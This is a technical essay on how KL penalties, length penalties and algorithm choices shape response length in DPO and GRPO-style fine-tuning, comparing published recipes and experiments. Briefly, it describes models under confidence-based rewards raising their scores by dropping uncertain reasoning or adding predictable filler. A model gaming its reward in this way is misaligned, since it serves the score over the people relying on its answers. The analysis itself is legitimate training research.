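Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on preferences without a reward model and without sampling from the policy. It starts from the equation for the best policy, in which the reward equals β times the total log ratio plus a constant for the prompt. DPO treats the current policy as if it were already the best policy for some reward, and adjusts it until that implicit reward agrees with people's choices. The loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

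$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log\frac{\pi(y_{w,t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_t)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_t)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability, and s_t is the text before each token. The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

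A large sum of log ratios raises a response's score here, whereas in PPO it lowers the score. These sums also don't estimate KL(policy || reference), because the responses come from a fixed dataset rather than from the policy.

DPO usually lengthens responses too. On the three datasets above, Singhal and colleagues found that average length rose after DPO from 100 to 164 tokens, from 203 to 248, and from 59 to 68.

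### Adding an explicit charge for length

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens versus 76 for dialogue, 38 versus 35 for summaries), but DPO produced responses about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β gave longer responses, as in the PPO experiment on WebGPT.

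The remedy, R-DPO, subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is a fixed coefficient. This adds the fixed per-token penalty that the basic objective lacks, while keeping the KL penalty. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, each extra token reduces a response's odds by about 10% if the reward stays the same. Repeating the DPO derivation adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the difference inside σ. The update is therefore weaker when the chosen response is the longer one, because length already accounts for part of the preference, and stronger when the chosen response is shorter.

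R-DPO kept response lengths much closer to the starting model's. The results also showed that a short average response is not a reliable sign that a policy has stayed near its reference. Models trained with a low β and the length term wrote about as much as ordinary DPO models with a β of 0.5, but moved significantly further from the reference. GPT-4, as judge, also preferred them more often, by nearly 20 percentage points on dialogue and 15 on summaries. In another run, at a β of 0.1, the length term produced a model that wrote shorter responses and was closer to the reference.

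Park and colleagues also calculated the implicit reward of responses that the trained policies wrote themselves. Apart from the factor β, this reward is the total log ratio that a summed KL penalty would charge for. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in this reward, but little or none for the dataset's responses. If the charge per token were fixed, length would explain all of the variance. Longer responses still tended to have larger totals, either because small departures from the reference model accumulated or because the policy had learned an implicit preference for length.

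Recipes with an explicit reward also combine KL and length penalties. *AutoRule* (2025), for example, uses a KL term and subtracts one unit of reward for every 600 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger length penalty in GRPO, 0.04 or 0.08 per token, with a β of 0.02. At that β, the KL penalty would reach 0.04 at every token only if the policy differed from the reference by 2 nats at each one. The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred with the KL penalty alone.

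### Comparing the same number of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO produces long responses partly because its loss sums log ratios over tokens. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and every log ratio in both is 0.01. The sums are 2 nats and 1 nat, so the chosen response appears better even though the policy favours each token equally. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and underestimates that of short ones, so the model learns to write longer responses.

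Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and sums only those tokens' log ratios. In the example, both sums become 1 nat and the difference disappears. The method works less well if the departure is concentrated in a few tokens. If a single token in the long response accounted for all 2 nats, SamPO would miss it half the time.

At the exact optimum, the full sum of log ratios correctly matches the reward at any length, so any justification for SamPO must come from what happens during training. At the start of training, every log ratio is zero and all pairs have equal weight, but a longer response contributes more terms to the gradient. As the difference between the sums grows, DPO gives the pair less weight, which counteracts the supposed bias. Lu and colleagues do not separate these two effects.

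Their experiments do show that the sums matter. They trained Tulu2-13B, an open instruction-following model, on 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter. Its average score on five benchmarks was 40.6 after DPO and 49.7 after SamPO on the same pairs. With pairs whose chosen responses were longer, the scores were almost equal, at 51.0 for DPO and 50.8 for SamPO.

The effect on length was less consistent. Lu and colleagues also ran R-DPO for comparison, and measured these averages in tokens:

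| Model and training data | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, general instructions | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, general instructions | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | not reported | 250 | 246 | 113 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | not reported | 54 | 47 | 70 |

For Tulu2, SamPO removed only 30% of the length that DPO had added. Llama3's responses did not get longer under DPO, and SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's. If unequal sums were the main cause of long responses, equalising them should have had a more consistent effect.

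Some developers divide each sum by the response's length instead. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, does this with a β of 5, on the grounds that the summed difference grows with the number of tokens. Dividing makes the effective coefficient depend on length. A β of 5 is then equivalent to a β of 0.1 on the undivided sum for a 50-token response, and 0.01 for a 500-token response.

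### When the preferred answers are shorter

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, offers the simpler explanation that DPO's responses are long because the chosen responses in the data are usually longer than the rejected ones. Data in which the chosen responses are shorter can test this. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to answer questions about stories, with prepared answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. For multiple-choice questions, the chosen answers averaged 61 words and the rejected ones 135.

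DPO now shortened the output, from an average of 28 words to 15 in the multiple-choice test, so the sums do not always push length in the same direction. SamPO reduced the average further, to two words, just the label "Answer" and a letter. Accuracy rose slightly with SamPO, from 56.2% to 57.3%, and fell to 54.6% with DPO. A method that only removed a length bias should have left the average closer to 28 words. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that SamPO no longer pushed down long rejected answers in proportion to their length, which left mainly the pull towards the format of the chosen answers, but they did not test this.

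The learning rate also mattered. Doubling it raised DPO's average answer length to 223 words, and more than a third of the answers no longer followed the required format.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's own method reverses the preference when the model's answer was factually correct, as it was in about two thirds of the pairs. Training then lowered the probability of most of the prepared answers, including the stop token at the end of each. In early runs, the model lost the ability to stop and repeated the same sentence up to the length limit. Leaving the stop token out of the sums prevented most of this, although 14% of responses still ran to the limit at the end of training.

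## Finding the size of the charge in verifiable-reward recipes

A checker's scores have a natural unit, unlike a reward model's. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a penalty of 0.1 takes away a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Published KL coefficients for this kind of training range from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and many recipes drop the KL term altogether. Simple arithmetic shows which of these coefficients could heavily penalize a longer response.

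### Converting nats into reward

Suppose a longer response adds ΔD nats of expected divergence and raises the chance of a correct answer by Δp. With a reward of 0 or 1, the objective favours the longer response when

$$\Delta p > \beta\,\Delta D$$

If a response has 300 extra tokens with an average log ratio of 0.01 nats, and β is 0.04, those tokens add 3 nats and reduce the reward by 0.12. They raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points. With 10,000 extra tokens at 0.001 nats each and a β of 0.001, the tokens add 10 nats but reduce the reward by only 0.01, so the chance of a correct answer has to rise by just over one percentage point. Both examples use invented log ratios and assume that the code sums the log ratios and subtracts the total, multiplied by β, from the reward.

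On the same assumption, the coefficients in published recipes translate as follows:

| β | Cost of 10 extra nats | Cost of continuing once where the reference would stop 99% of the time | Nats that would cancel a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 10,000 |

Some recipes give −1 for a wrong answer instead of 0. This doubles the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, so the same KL penalty matters half as much.

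A model can reach perfect accuracy with a small KL penalty. By the earlier algebra for the exact objective, always solving a problem that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts requires a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the reference. At a β of 0.001, the minimum penalty is 0.007, regardless of answer length. Drift that earns no reward adds to this penalty.

Most recipes with verifiable rewards put the penalty in the loss, where later tokens' terms don't penalise the decision to continue. For these recipes, comparing the penalty's push on a single token with the reward's makes more sense. If half the responses in a GRPO group are correct, the correct ones have a normalised score of +1 and the others −1, so the reward pushes each token with a weight of 1. With the k3 estimator in the loss, the penalty's push against a token that the policy overuses relative to the reference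 model cannot exceed β. The penalty's push is therefore at most 4% of the reward's when β is 0.04, and at most 0.1% when β is 0.001.

This comparison understates the penalty's effect on tokens that don't affect success. The reward raises such a token's probability in correct responses and lowers it in wrong ones, and these changes mostly cancel over many samples. The penalty keeps pulling the probability towards the reference model's, so even a small coefficient can have a visible effect over a long training run.

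### Where the divergence falls within a response

An average of 0.001 nats per token could mean a slight shift everywhere or a large shift at a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measured which occurs by comparing Qwen2.5-32B before and after training on verifiable rewards. The team used responses that the trained models wrote to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and compared the original and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position, given the same preceding text.

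The team made the same comparison as a KL penalty but used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. One trained model came from *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University with no KL penalty. The other was trained using GRPO with a KL penalty, the approach that *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes. JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model.

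The penalty may not account for the difference between the two models. DAPO also loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. When the team varied only that limit on a smaller model, the tighter limit concentrated the changes in fewer tokens.

The charge for an ordinary added token is therefore close to zero, even in a model trained without any penalty. The tokens with little divergence were mostly numerals, operators and structural parts of mathematical expressions. Once the trained model had started a line of reasoning, the original model would usually have continued it in much the same way.

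*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) found a similar pattern in KL itself, though between a student and a teacher rather than a policy and its reference. Three quarters of the tokens had very low divergence, often near zero, and only the remaining quarter differed significantly.

The share of unchanged positions doesn't determine the total penalty for a response, because a large sum can come from divergence concentrated in a minority of tokens or from small divergences at many. If 17% of a 10,000-token response, or 1,700 tokens, averaged 0.05 nats each, they would total 85 nats. When two distributions are close, their KL divergence is about four times their JS divergence, so a JS value of 0.001 at every one of 10,000 tokens corresponds to roughly 40 nats. A summed penalty on those 40 nats would be about 1.6 at a β of 0.04 and 0.04 at a β of 0.001.

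Divergence was highest near the start of responses, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of approach, and the later rise to answer formatting and stopping. Individual responses had sharp peaks throughout. Because the team plotted divergence against relative position, the curve doesn't show whether longer responses had more total divergence.

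The team also tested whether the few large changes mattered. They let the original model write and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, which progressively recovered the gains from training. In the reverse test, inserting a similarly small number of the original model's choices lowered the trained model's accuracy to the original level. A summed penalty would thus fall largely on the decisions that improve the answer, and hardly at all on much of the text that carries them out.

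Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, changed the same model much more broadly, raising divergence across the whole response. The choice of reference model therefore affects how closely the penalty resembles a fixed amount per token. If developers used a model from before supervised fine-tuning as the reference, the policy would incur a penalty at many more tokens, and the total penalty would grow almost in proportion to response length.

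### How developers set the coefficient

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used a β of 0.04. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer mathematics questions in at most 1,024 tokens. The reward came from a reward model trained on checked answers. The paper put the penalty in the loss, averaged over each response's tokens, because a penalty in the reward would complicate the calculation of GRPO's scores.

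*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training with PPO and a checker at larger KL coefficients. The developers tried values from 0.03 to 0.1 and chose 0.07 for the 7B model and 0.1 for the 13B model. PPO normally subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the conversion above applies more directly here than to GRPO. If the reward for a correct answer were 1, ten nats of divergence would cancel it at a coefficient of 0.1.

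*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cut the KL coefficient to 0.001 and allowed much longer responses. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, could write up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Training lasted 10,400 steps, and every 400 steps the current policy replaced the reference, which reset the measured divergence to zero. The paper explains that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration against stability.

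R1-Zero's smaller coefficient and longer length limit roughly offset each other. If the penalty is summed over tokens and the divergence is a steady 0.001 nats per token, the total penalty for a full-length response would be 0.041 at DeepSeekMath's settings, 0.033 at R1-Zero's first limit and 0.066 at its second. A small coefficient keeps the penalty on long responses small only if the divergence per token is also small or the code does not sum it.

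Several recipes from 2025 removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a long-reasoning policy can move far from the initial model during training, so restricting this movement is unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, argues that a rule-based checker removes the original reason for the penalty and that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. It also cites Open-Reasoner-Zero as evidence that performance may improve without the penalty.

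*Magistral* (2025), from Mistral, found that the policy diverged substantially under GRPO even with the penalty, and judged that running a reference model was not worth the compute. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the penalty.

Two of these recipes penalize length directly. *DAPO* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Beyond 16,384 tokens, it subtracts a penalty that rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, or about 0.00024 per token. A summed KL penalty with a β of 0.001 would need a divergence of 0.24 nats at every token to match that rate. Magistral's length penalty rises to only 0.1 near its length limit.

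*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged training, often called ProRL. The recipe puts a k3 KL penalty in the loss with a β of 0.0001, a tenth of R1's coefficient. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning. The developers reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

They say they keep the penalty to preserve randomness in the policy and keep training stable. They reset the reference because the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. GRPO's scores add up to zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero at the start of an update. Even with such a small coefficient, the KL term can therefore dominate the loss's value without dominating its gradient.

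In the third stage of training, responses suddenly grew longer despite the penalty, mainly because the model repeated its answers and did not produce a stop token. The developers then penalised responses that did not end properly, and length fell modestly. At a β of 0.0001, even a summed penalty would have been only 0.0005 for continuing past a point where the reference model would almost certainly stop.

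*DeepSeek-V3.2* sets the strength of the KL penalty by domain, because its developers found that different kinds of task benefit from different strengths. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could improve performance. To explore longer thinking in a variant called V3.2-Speciale, they reduced the explicit length penalty.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the divergence of its 7B reasoning model grew gradually over training, while responses became longer and then levelled off. The same learning could have produced both trends, so these curves alone do not show whether longer responses caused the divergence.

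Recipes from 2026 give further reasons for setting the coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and mathematics problems on two GPUs, whose memory could not hold both the policy and the reference. *AGPO* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, compared three coefficients and found that zero gave slightly higher accuracy. *Learning When to Think* (2026) removed the KL term so that the model could learn to reason less.

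| Recipe | Coefficient and placement | Reference | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04, in the loss | Replaced each round in the iterative version | Placement in the loss keeps GRPO's scores simple |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 0.07 or 0.1, with PPO | Not compared here | Selected from a range of values |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001, in the loss | Replaced every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability |
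| *DAPO* | None | None | Long-reasoning policies move far from the start anyway |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | None | None | Checkers remove the original concern; saves memory |
| *Magistral* | None | None | Policy diverges regardless; saves computation |
| *UloRL* | None | None | Follows DAPO |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001, in the loss | Reset when progress stalls | Preserves randomness and stability |
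| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain, in the loss | Fixed within the published formula | Domains benefit from different strengths |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | None | GPU memory |
| *AGPO* | Zero preferred | Used only in the comparison runs | Slightly higher accuracy |
| *Learning When to Think* | None | None | Freedom to answer quickly or stop early |

### The case for dropping the penalty

The least disputed argument for dropping the KL penalty is that doing so saves memory and computation. A reference model is usually as large as the policy and must process every response the policy generates. That computation grows with response length, whatever the KL coefficient.

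The argument that the policy should be free to move away from its reference is less straightforward. It works only if the movement is beneficial, since the penalty is meant to restrict movement. *Sparse but Critical* suggests that it is beneficial in mathematics, because the few tokens that changed most accounted for the gains. The paper also found that most of the DAPO policy's next-token distributions barely changed, which qualifies DAPO's description of the policy as diverging significantly.

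Checkers weaken the original case for the penalty but don't remove it, because some checkers reward poor text, as in the instruction-following experiment by Yoon and colleagues.

The direct evidence on accuracy slightly favours dropping the KL penalty. *AGPO* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with KL coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. On five sets of mathematics problems, single-attempt accuracy was 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points higher with no penalty than with a coefficient of 0.001. Differences this small could depend on the training method, which puts more weight than ordinary GRPO on making wrong answers less likely.

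### The case for keeping it

*Scaling Up RL* offers the clearest evidence that a tiny coefficient can matter. Under GRPO without a penalty, the entropy of the policy's outputs dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A β of 0.0001 reduced this collapse, as did DAPO's looser limit on updates and an adaptive entropy bonus. The final recipe combined the penalty with DAPO's limit.

They also answer the argument that reasoning policies need to move far from their starting point, which they think applies mostly to base models with no supervised training. They see more value in keeping a model near its reference when it can already reason coherently, because it has more to lose.

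Long runs without a penalty can deteriorate. *AGPO* reports a noticeable decline when training with a β of zero continued for hundreds of steps, even though zero gave the best scores at the point its developers chose. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a more severe failure in small models trained from scratch, where GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end, and its error rose during training. But the KL term in that experiment compared the policy with the version that had generated the current samples, so the result supports limiting each round of updates and provides little evidence about the value of a fixed reference.

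The evidence on whether omitting the penalty reduces diversity is mixed. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) measured the share of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. The share fell from 88.0% to 79.7% with DAPO training, which suggests that the model lost some of its less common ways of solving problems, but this run does not isolate the effect of omitting the penalty. In *AGPO*'s comparison of penalty coefficients, the 256-attempt scores differed by less than one percentage point, and a β of zero scored highest or tied for highest on every set. The paper argues that its emphasis on wrong answers makes the penalty less necessary.

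A reference model might also help a policy keep skills that the current training does not reward. However, *Magistral* found that, at least on its own data, reinforcement learning on text without any KL penalty maintained or improved the model's instruction following, function calling and image understanding. *DeepSeek-V3.2* protects earlier skills by training on reasoning, agent and general tasks in a single stage. Developers who train on one narrow kind of problem have less of this protection.

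### Length as a stated reason

Most recipes that drop the penalty do not cite length as a reason. *DeepSeek-R1* discusses length in an appendix that compares GRPO with PPO. It explains that PPO penalises cumulative divergence because it subtracts a penalty at each token and maximises the total reward. This "may implicitly penalize the length of the response" and keep responses from growing. GRPO avoids this by putting the penalty in the loss.

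The appendix is right about the effect of placement, but the penalty grows with length only if the policy keeps departing from the reference. The accompanying experiment compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, so it does not test whether PPO's penalty shortened responses. PPO scored lower at the default settings mostly because of a different parameter, and tuning it nearly closed the gap.

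*Learning When to Think* trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs, starting from a distilled model that rarely answers quickly or stops its reasoning early. A KL penalty for departing from that model would discourage short responses, the opposite of penalizing extra steps, so the recipe sets β to zero. A fixed penalty per token would have encouraged the shorter responses its developers wanted. DeepSeek's developers had the reverse problem, since their policy was learning to write far more than its starting model.

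## Judging what removing the penalty does to length

In published experiments, removing the KL penalty has no consistent effect on length. Responses grew more without the penalty in one well-known comparison, but they shrank by more than half in other runs without it. Few studies measured length while changing only the KL term, and several other parts of a training recipe can also lengthen or shorten responses.

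### Why a reward for correctness leaves length open

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there is no penalty, every policy that is always correct has an average reward of 1, however long its answers are. Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies tie and that the objective doesn't favor any of them. The average answer length of a best policy can therefore lie anywhere between the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers.

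Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. For any policy q that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; -\log A_1 \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_*)$$

where A₁ is the reference's success rate and p_* is the filtered model, the reference with its wrong answers removed. The first term is the same for all these policies, and the second is zero only for the filtered model. This is why a vanishing penalty selects the filtered model.

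Suppose three quarters of the reference's correct answers have 300 tokens and the rest have 3,000. The filtered model then averages 975 tokens. A policy that gives only the long correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference, has an extra divergence of 1.39 nats. One that does the same with the short answers has an extra 0.29 nats. With β at 0.001, these reduce the objective by only 0.0014 and 0.0003, which training noise could easily hide. With β at zero, both policies have the same objective.

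The training method then determines which of the tied policies emerges. In an idealised case where each whole response has its own logit, ordinary gradient ascent raises the logits of correct responses in proportion to their current probabilities, so correct responses that are already more likely gain probability relative to the others, whether they are short or long. A method that multiplies the odds of every correct response by the same factor at each update would preserve their proportions and approach the filtered model. Both methods can reach perfect accuracy without a penalty, yet produce different average lengths.

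A small penalty may also fail to preserve the reference's lengths if the network cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman compares two policies for a problem with five possible answers, three of them correct. One is right 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With these numbers, the objective prefers the second policy at any β below about 0.064. If a network could gain five percentage points of accuracy by nearly always writing one kind of long answer, a weak penalty would not stop it from doing so.

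### Experiments that changed the KL term

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pretrained, on mathematics and reasoning problems. They used PPO with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. In one comparison, they trained with a KL term in the loss, with one in the reward, and with none. The run without a KL term had the best average score on three test sets, and its responses lengthened more than those of the penalised runs.

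*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, cites these experiments as evidence that KL regularisation can significantly restrict growth in length. The original paper supports the direction of the effect but does not establish that the penalty acted on length itself. It gives no KL coefficients or token counts for these runs, and it reports that both forms of the penalty slowed training.

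Slower training could explain the shorter responses. In this recipe, reward and length rose together, so a run that learned more slowly would also have shorter responses at any given training step. Using more training data also increased both reward and length, as did making only one update from each batch of samples. Separating slower learning from a direct restraint on length would require comparing responses from the points where the runs reached the same accuracy.

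The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) isolates the KL term more clearly but does not compare lengths. Its developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was also the reference, with k3 in the loss and a β of 0.001. They then continued from that checkpoint with β either unchanged or set to zero, and with a cap of about 16,000 tokens. With the penalty, the divergence fell quickly towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much, so the developers set β to zero in every stage of their final recipe.

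A penalty this small can thus strongly affect a policy, but here it might have made responses longer. The reference averaged about 12,500 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, and the first training stage of the final recipe reduced this to about 5,400. Pulling such a policy back towards its reference would probably lengthen its responses.

In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty only to the 80% of tokens in each response at which the policy's next-token distribution had the lowest entropy. They exempted the other 20% because they thought these were often turning points in the reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on programming problems with a KL coefficient of 0, 0.001 or 0.005 on the 80%, and it scored 26.6, 29.4 and 26.2, respectively, on LiveCodeBench v5.

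Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model repeated itself more. The penalty may therefore have prevented some useless text, although repetition can rise without outputs getting longer. Allowing larger updates to low-entropy tokens had a similar effect to weakening the penalty on them, so the result of removing the KL term also depends on the other limits in the training recipe.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a model of the same size on programming problems without a KL penalty. They rewarded the model for confidence in its own text instead of running tests, using four measures that each averaged over the response's tokens. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. In a run that rewarded passing tests, also without a KL penalty, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

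One of the four confidence measures was the average log-probability of the response's tokens. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, a bonus based on a similar average under the reference model made responses much longer. A model can raise such an average by leaving out uncertain reasoning or adding predictable filler, so the formula alone does not determine whether length rises or falls.

Jin and colleagues also compared a β of zero with 0.005 while holding the other settings fixed. They conclude that collapse appears inevitable with confidence rewards. They list the number of samples per prompt and the sampling temperature as the settings that affected how fast it happened. This suggests that the KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

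Some developers use the penalty in only part of training. *KairosVL* (2026), a study of reasoning about time series, compared using the penalty in both rounds, in neither, and in the first round only. It concludes that the penalty helps while the model learns to recognise patterns, but that removing it in the later reasoning round allows more varied reasoning and better performance.

The following comparisons changed only the KL term, as far as their descriptions show:

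| Study | KL settings | Evidence on length | Evidence on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | In the loss, in the reward, or none | Grew more with none | Best with none |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0.001 or 0 in the second stage | No comparison of lengths | Improved more at 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0, 0.001 or 0.005 on low-entropy tokens | More repetition at 0 | Best at 0.001 |
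| Jin and colleagues | 0 or 0.005 | Collapse judged inevitable with confidence rewards | Early gains, then decline |
| *KairosVL* | Both rounds, first round only, or neither | No direct evidence | Favours first round only |

### A collapse with only the KL term active

One experiment appears to show the KL penalty shortening responses by itself. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on four competition problems that it never solved. Every response received zero reward and therefore a GRPO score of zero, so only the KL term in the loss could change the model. The model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, although the cap was 24,576.

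Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this was "likely because shorter responses incur lower KL penalties than longer ones". The exact objective does not support this explanation. Training started with the policy equal to the reference, so the penalty was already zero at every length. Moving towards very short responses, which the reference rarely produced, could only raise it, so minimising the KL penalty alone would have left the policy unchanged.

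Something else must first have moved the policy away from the reference, and small numerical differences between the two copies of the model could have done so. The researchers used the Adam optimiser, which scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so even very small errors can produce sizeable updates. This kind of drift can greatly shorten long responses, because they depend on a very low probability of stopping at each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens on average has an average stopping probability of about 0.01% per token, and raising it to 1.25% everywhere reduces the average length to 80 tokens.

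Fatemi and colleagues describe the KL term as part of the loss, which normally leaves mismatch at later tokens out of each token's update. If the code instead put the penalty in the reward, that mismatch could add a push towards stopping once the policy had drifted, as it did for MiniLLM's students, and GRPO's normalisation would amplify the push.

The size of the collapse is also uncertain. The text describes outputs in general as extremely short, but the graph's caption refers to the *minimum* response length. If each step included eight responses to each of the four problems, the minimum would be the shortest of 32 responses. If each response had a 5% chance of being under 80 tokens, at least one would be that short in about 81% of steps, even if the average remained long.

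A second experiment in the same paper provides some evidence that the penalty is not a fixed charge per token. It ran GRPO on eight problems that the model always solved, so the GRPO scores were again zero and the KL term dominated the loss. Responses to test questions first became shorter, then fluctuated in length instead of collapsing. But by then the policy had moved away from the reference, so the penalty may have been pulling it back towards longer responses.

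Repeating the run on unsolvable problems with β set to zero would be a useful control. With no reward signal and no penalty, length should change only through random variation. Two more runs with the penalty restored, using the same KL estimator first in the loss and then in the reward, and recording the stopping probability at each token, would show whether mismatch at later tokens causes the collapse.

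### Truncation and the length cap

Length caps can shorten responses without any KL penalty. In the first stage of Skywork's recipe, the software cut off responses at about 8,000 tokens. About 40% initially reached this limit and earned zero because they had no final answer. The measured accuracy was therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})$$

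In the first 100 steps of training, most of the improvement in overall accuracy came from finishing more responses, while accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply. A hypothetical model that finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right has an overall accuracy of 42%. If it learns to finish 90% but gets only 60% of those right, its overall accuracy rises to 54%.

The developers tested this explanation by changing how training treated unfinished responses. In two variants, these responses no longer contributed to the reward part of the update. The first variant still counted them in the group's average reward, and the second excluded them from the average too. Responses shortened less in both variants, and the share that reached the cap increased in the second. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens at test time, all the variants had the same accuracy on AIME 2024.

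Later, the developers raised the training cap to about 16,000 tokens, and both response length and accuracy immediately began to rise. The KL coefficient was zero before and after the change, so it cannot explain why length first fell and then rose.

The first stage also produced a near tie in accuracy of the kind the theory allows. With the larger test cap, the trained model's 5,400-token responses were about as accurate as the original model's 12,500-token ones. Without the training cap, a reward for correctness alone would have favored neither length by much.

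### When longer responses earn more reward

A longer response gives a model more chances to detect a mistake or try another approach. With β at zero, training favors any increase in accuracy, however many extra tokens it takes.

The training curves in Hu and colleagues' study are consistent with this explanation. The team looked for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively", and found that correct responses containing them were longer than the average response throughout training. Around step 680, reward, overall length and the length of these reflective responses all began to rise faster. But harder problems may require both more reflection and more text, so the curves do not prove that the extra tokens raised accuracy.

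In other models, wrong answers are much longer than right ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 7,462 tokens for correct answers to AIME 2024 problems and 14,269 for wrong answers. If the same pattern held within each problem, removing wrong answers would shorten the average response. But these averages mix easy and hard problems, and the best policy's change in length depends on how length relates to success within each problem.

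Fatemi and colleagues then trained this model with PPO on eight mathematics problems, without an explicit length penalty. Across four test sets, the average response length fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. On one of them, AIME 2024, length fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens and accuracy fell from 32.5% to 30.0%. Because accuracy fell on that test, replacing long wrong answers with short correct ones cannot by itself explain the shorter responses.

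### How the algorithm divides the reward between tokens

GRPO usually divides the reward term by response length, so each token in a longer response gets less weight. Zhang and colleagues explain in their account of Dr. GRPO that this favours shorter responses among correct answers and longer ones among wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes this division and also stops dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation.

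Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response also has more tokens, so its total weight need not shrink. That is true of the whole response, but a single early token may determine whether the answer is short or long. At that token, a 100-token answer gets ten times the weight of a 1,000-token one, and updates to later tokens do not directly change this. In their own analysis, Fatemi and colleagues also find that GRPO usually reinforces the shorter of two correct responses more strongly.

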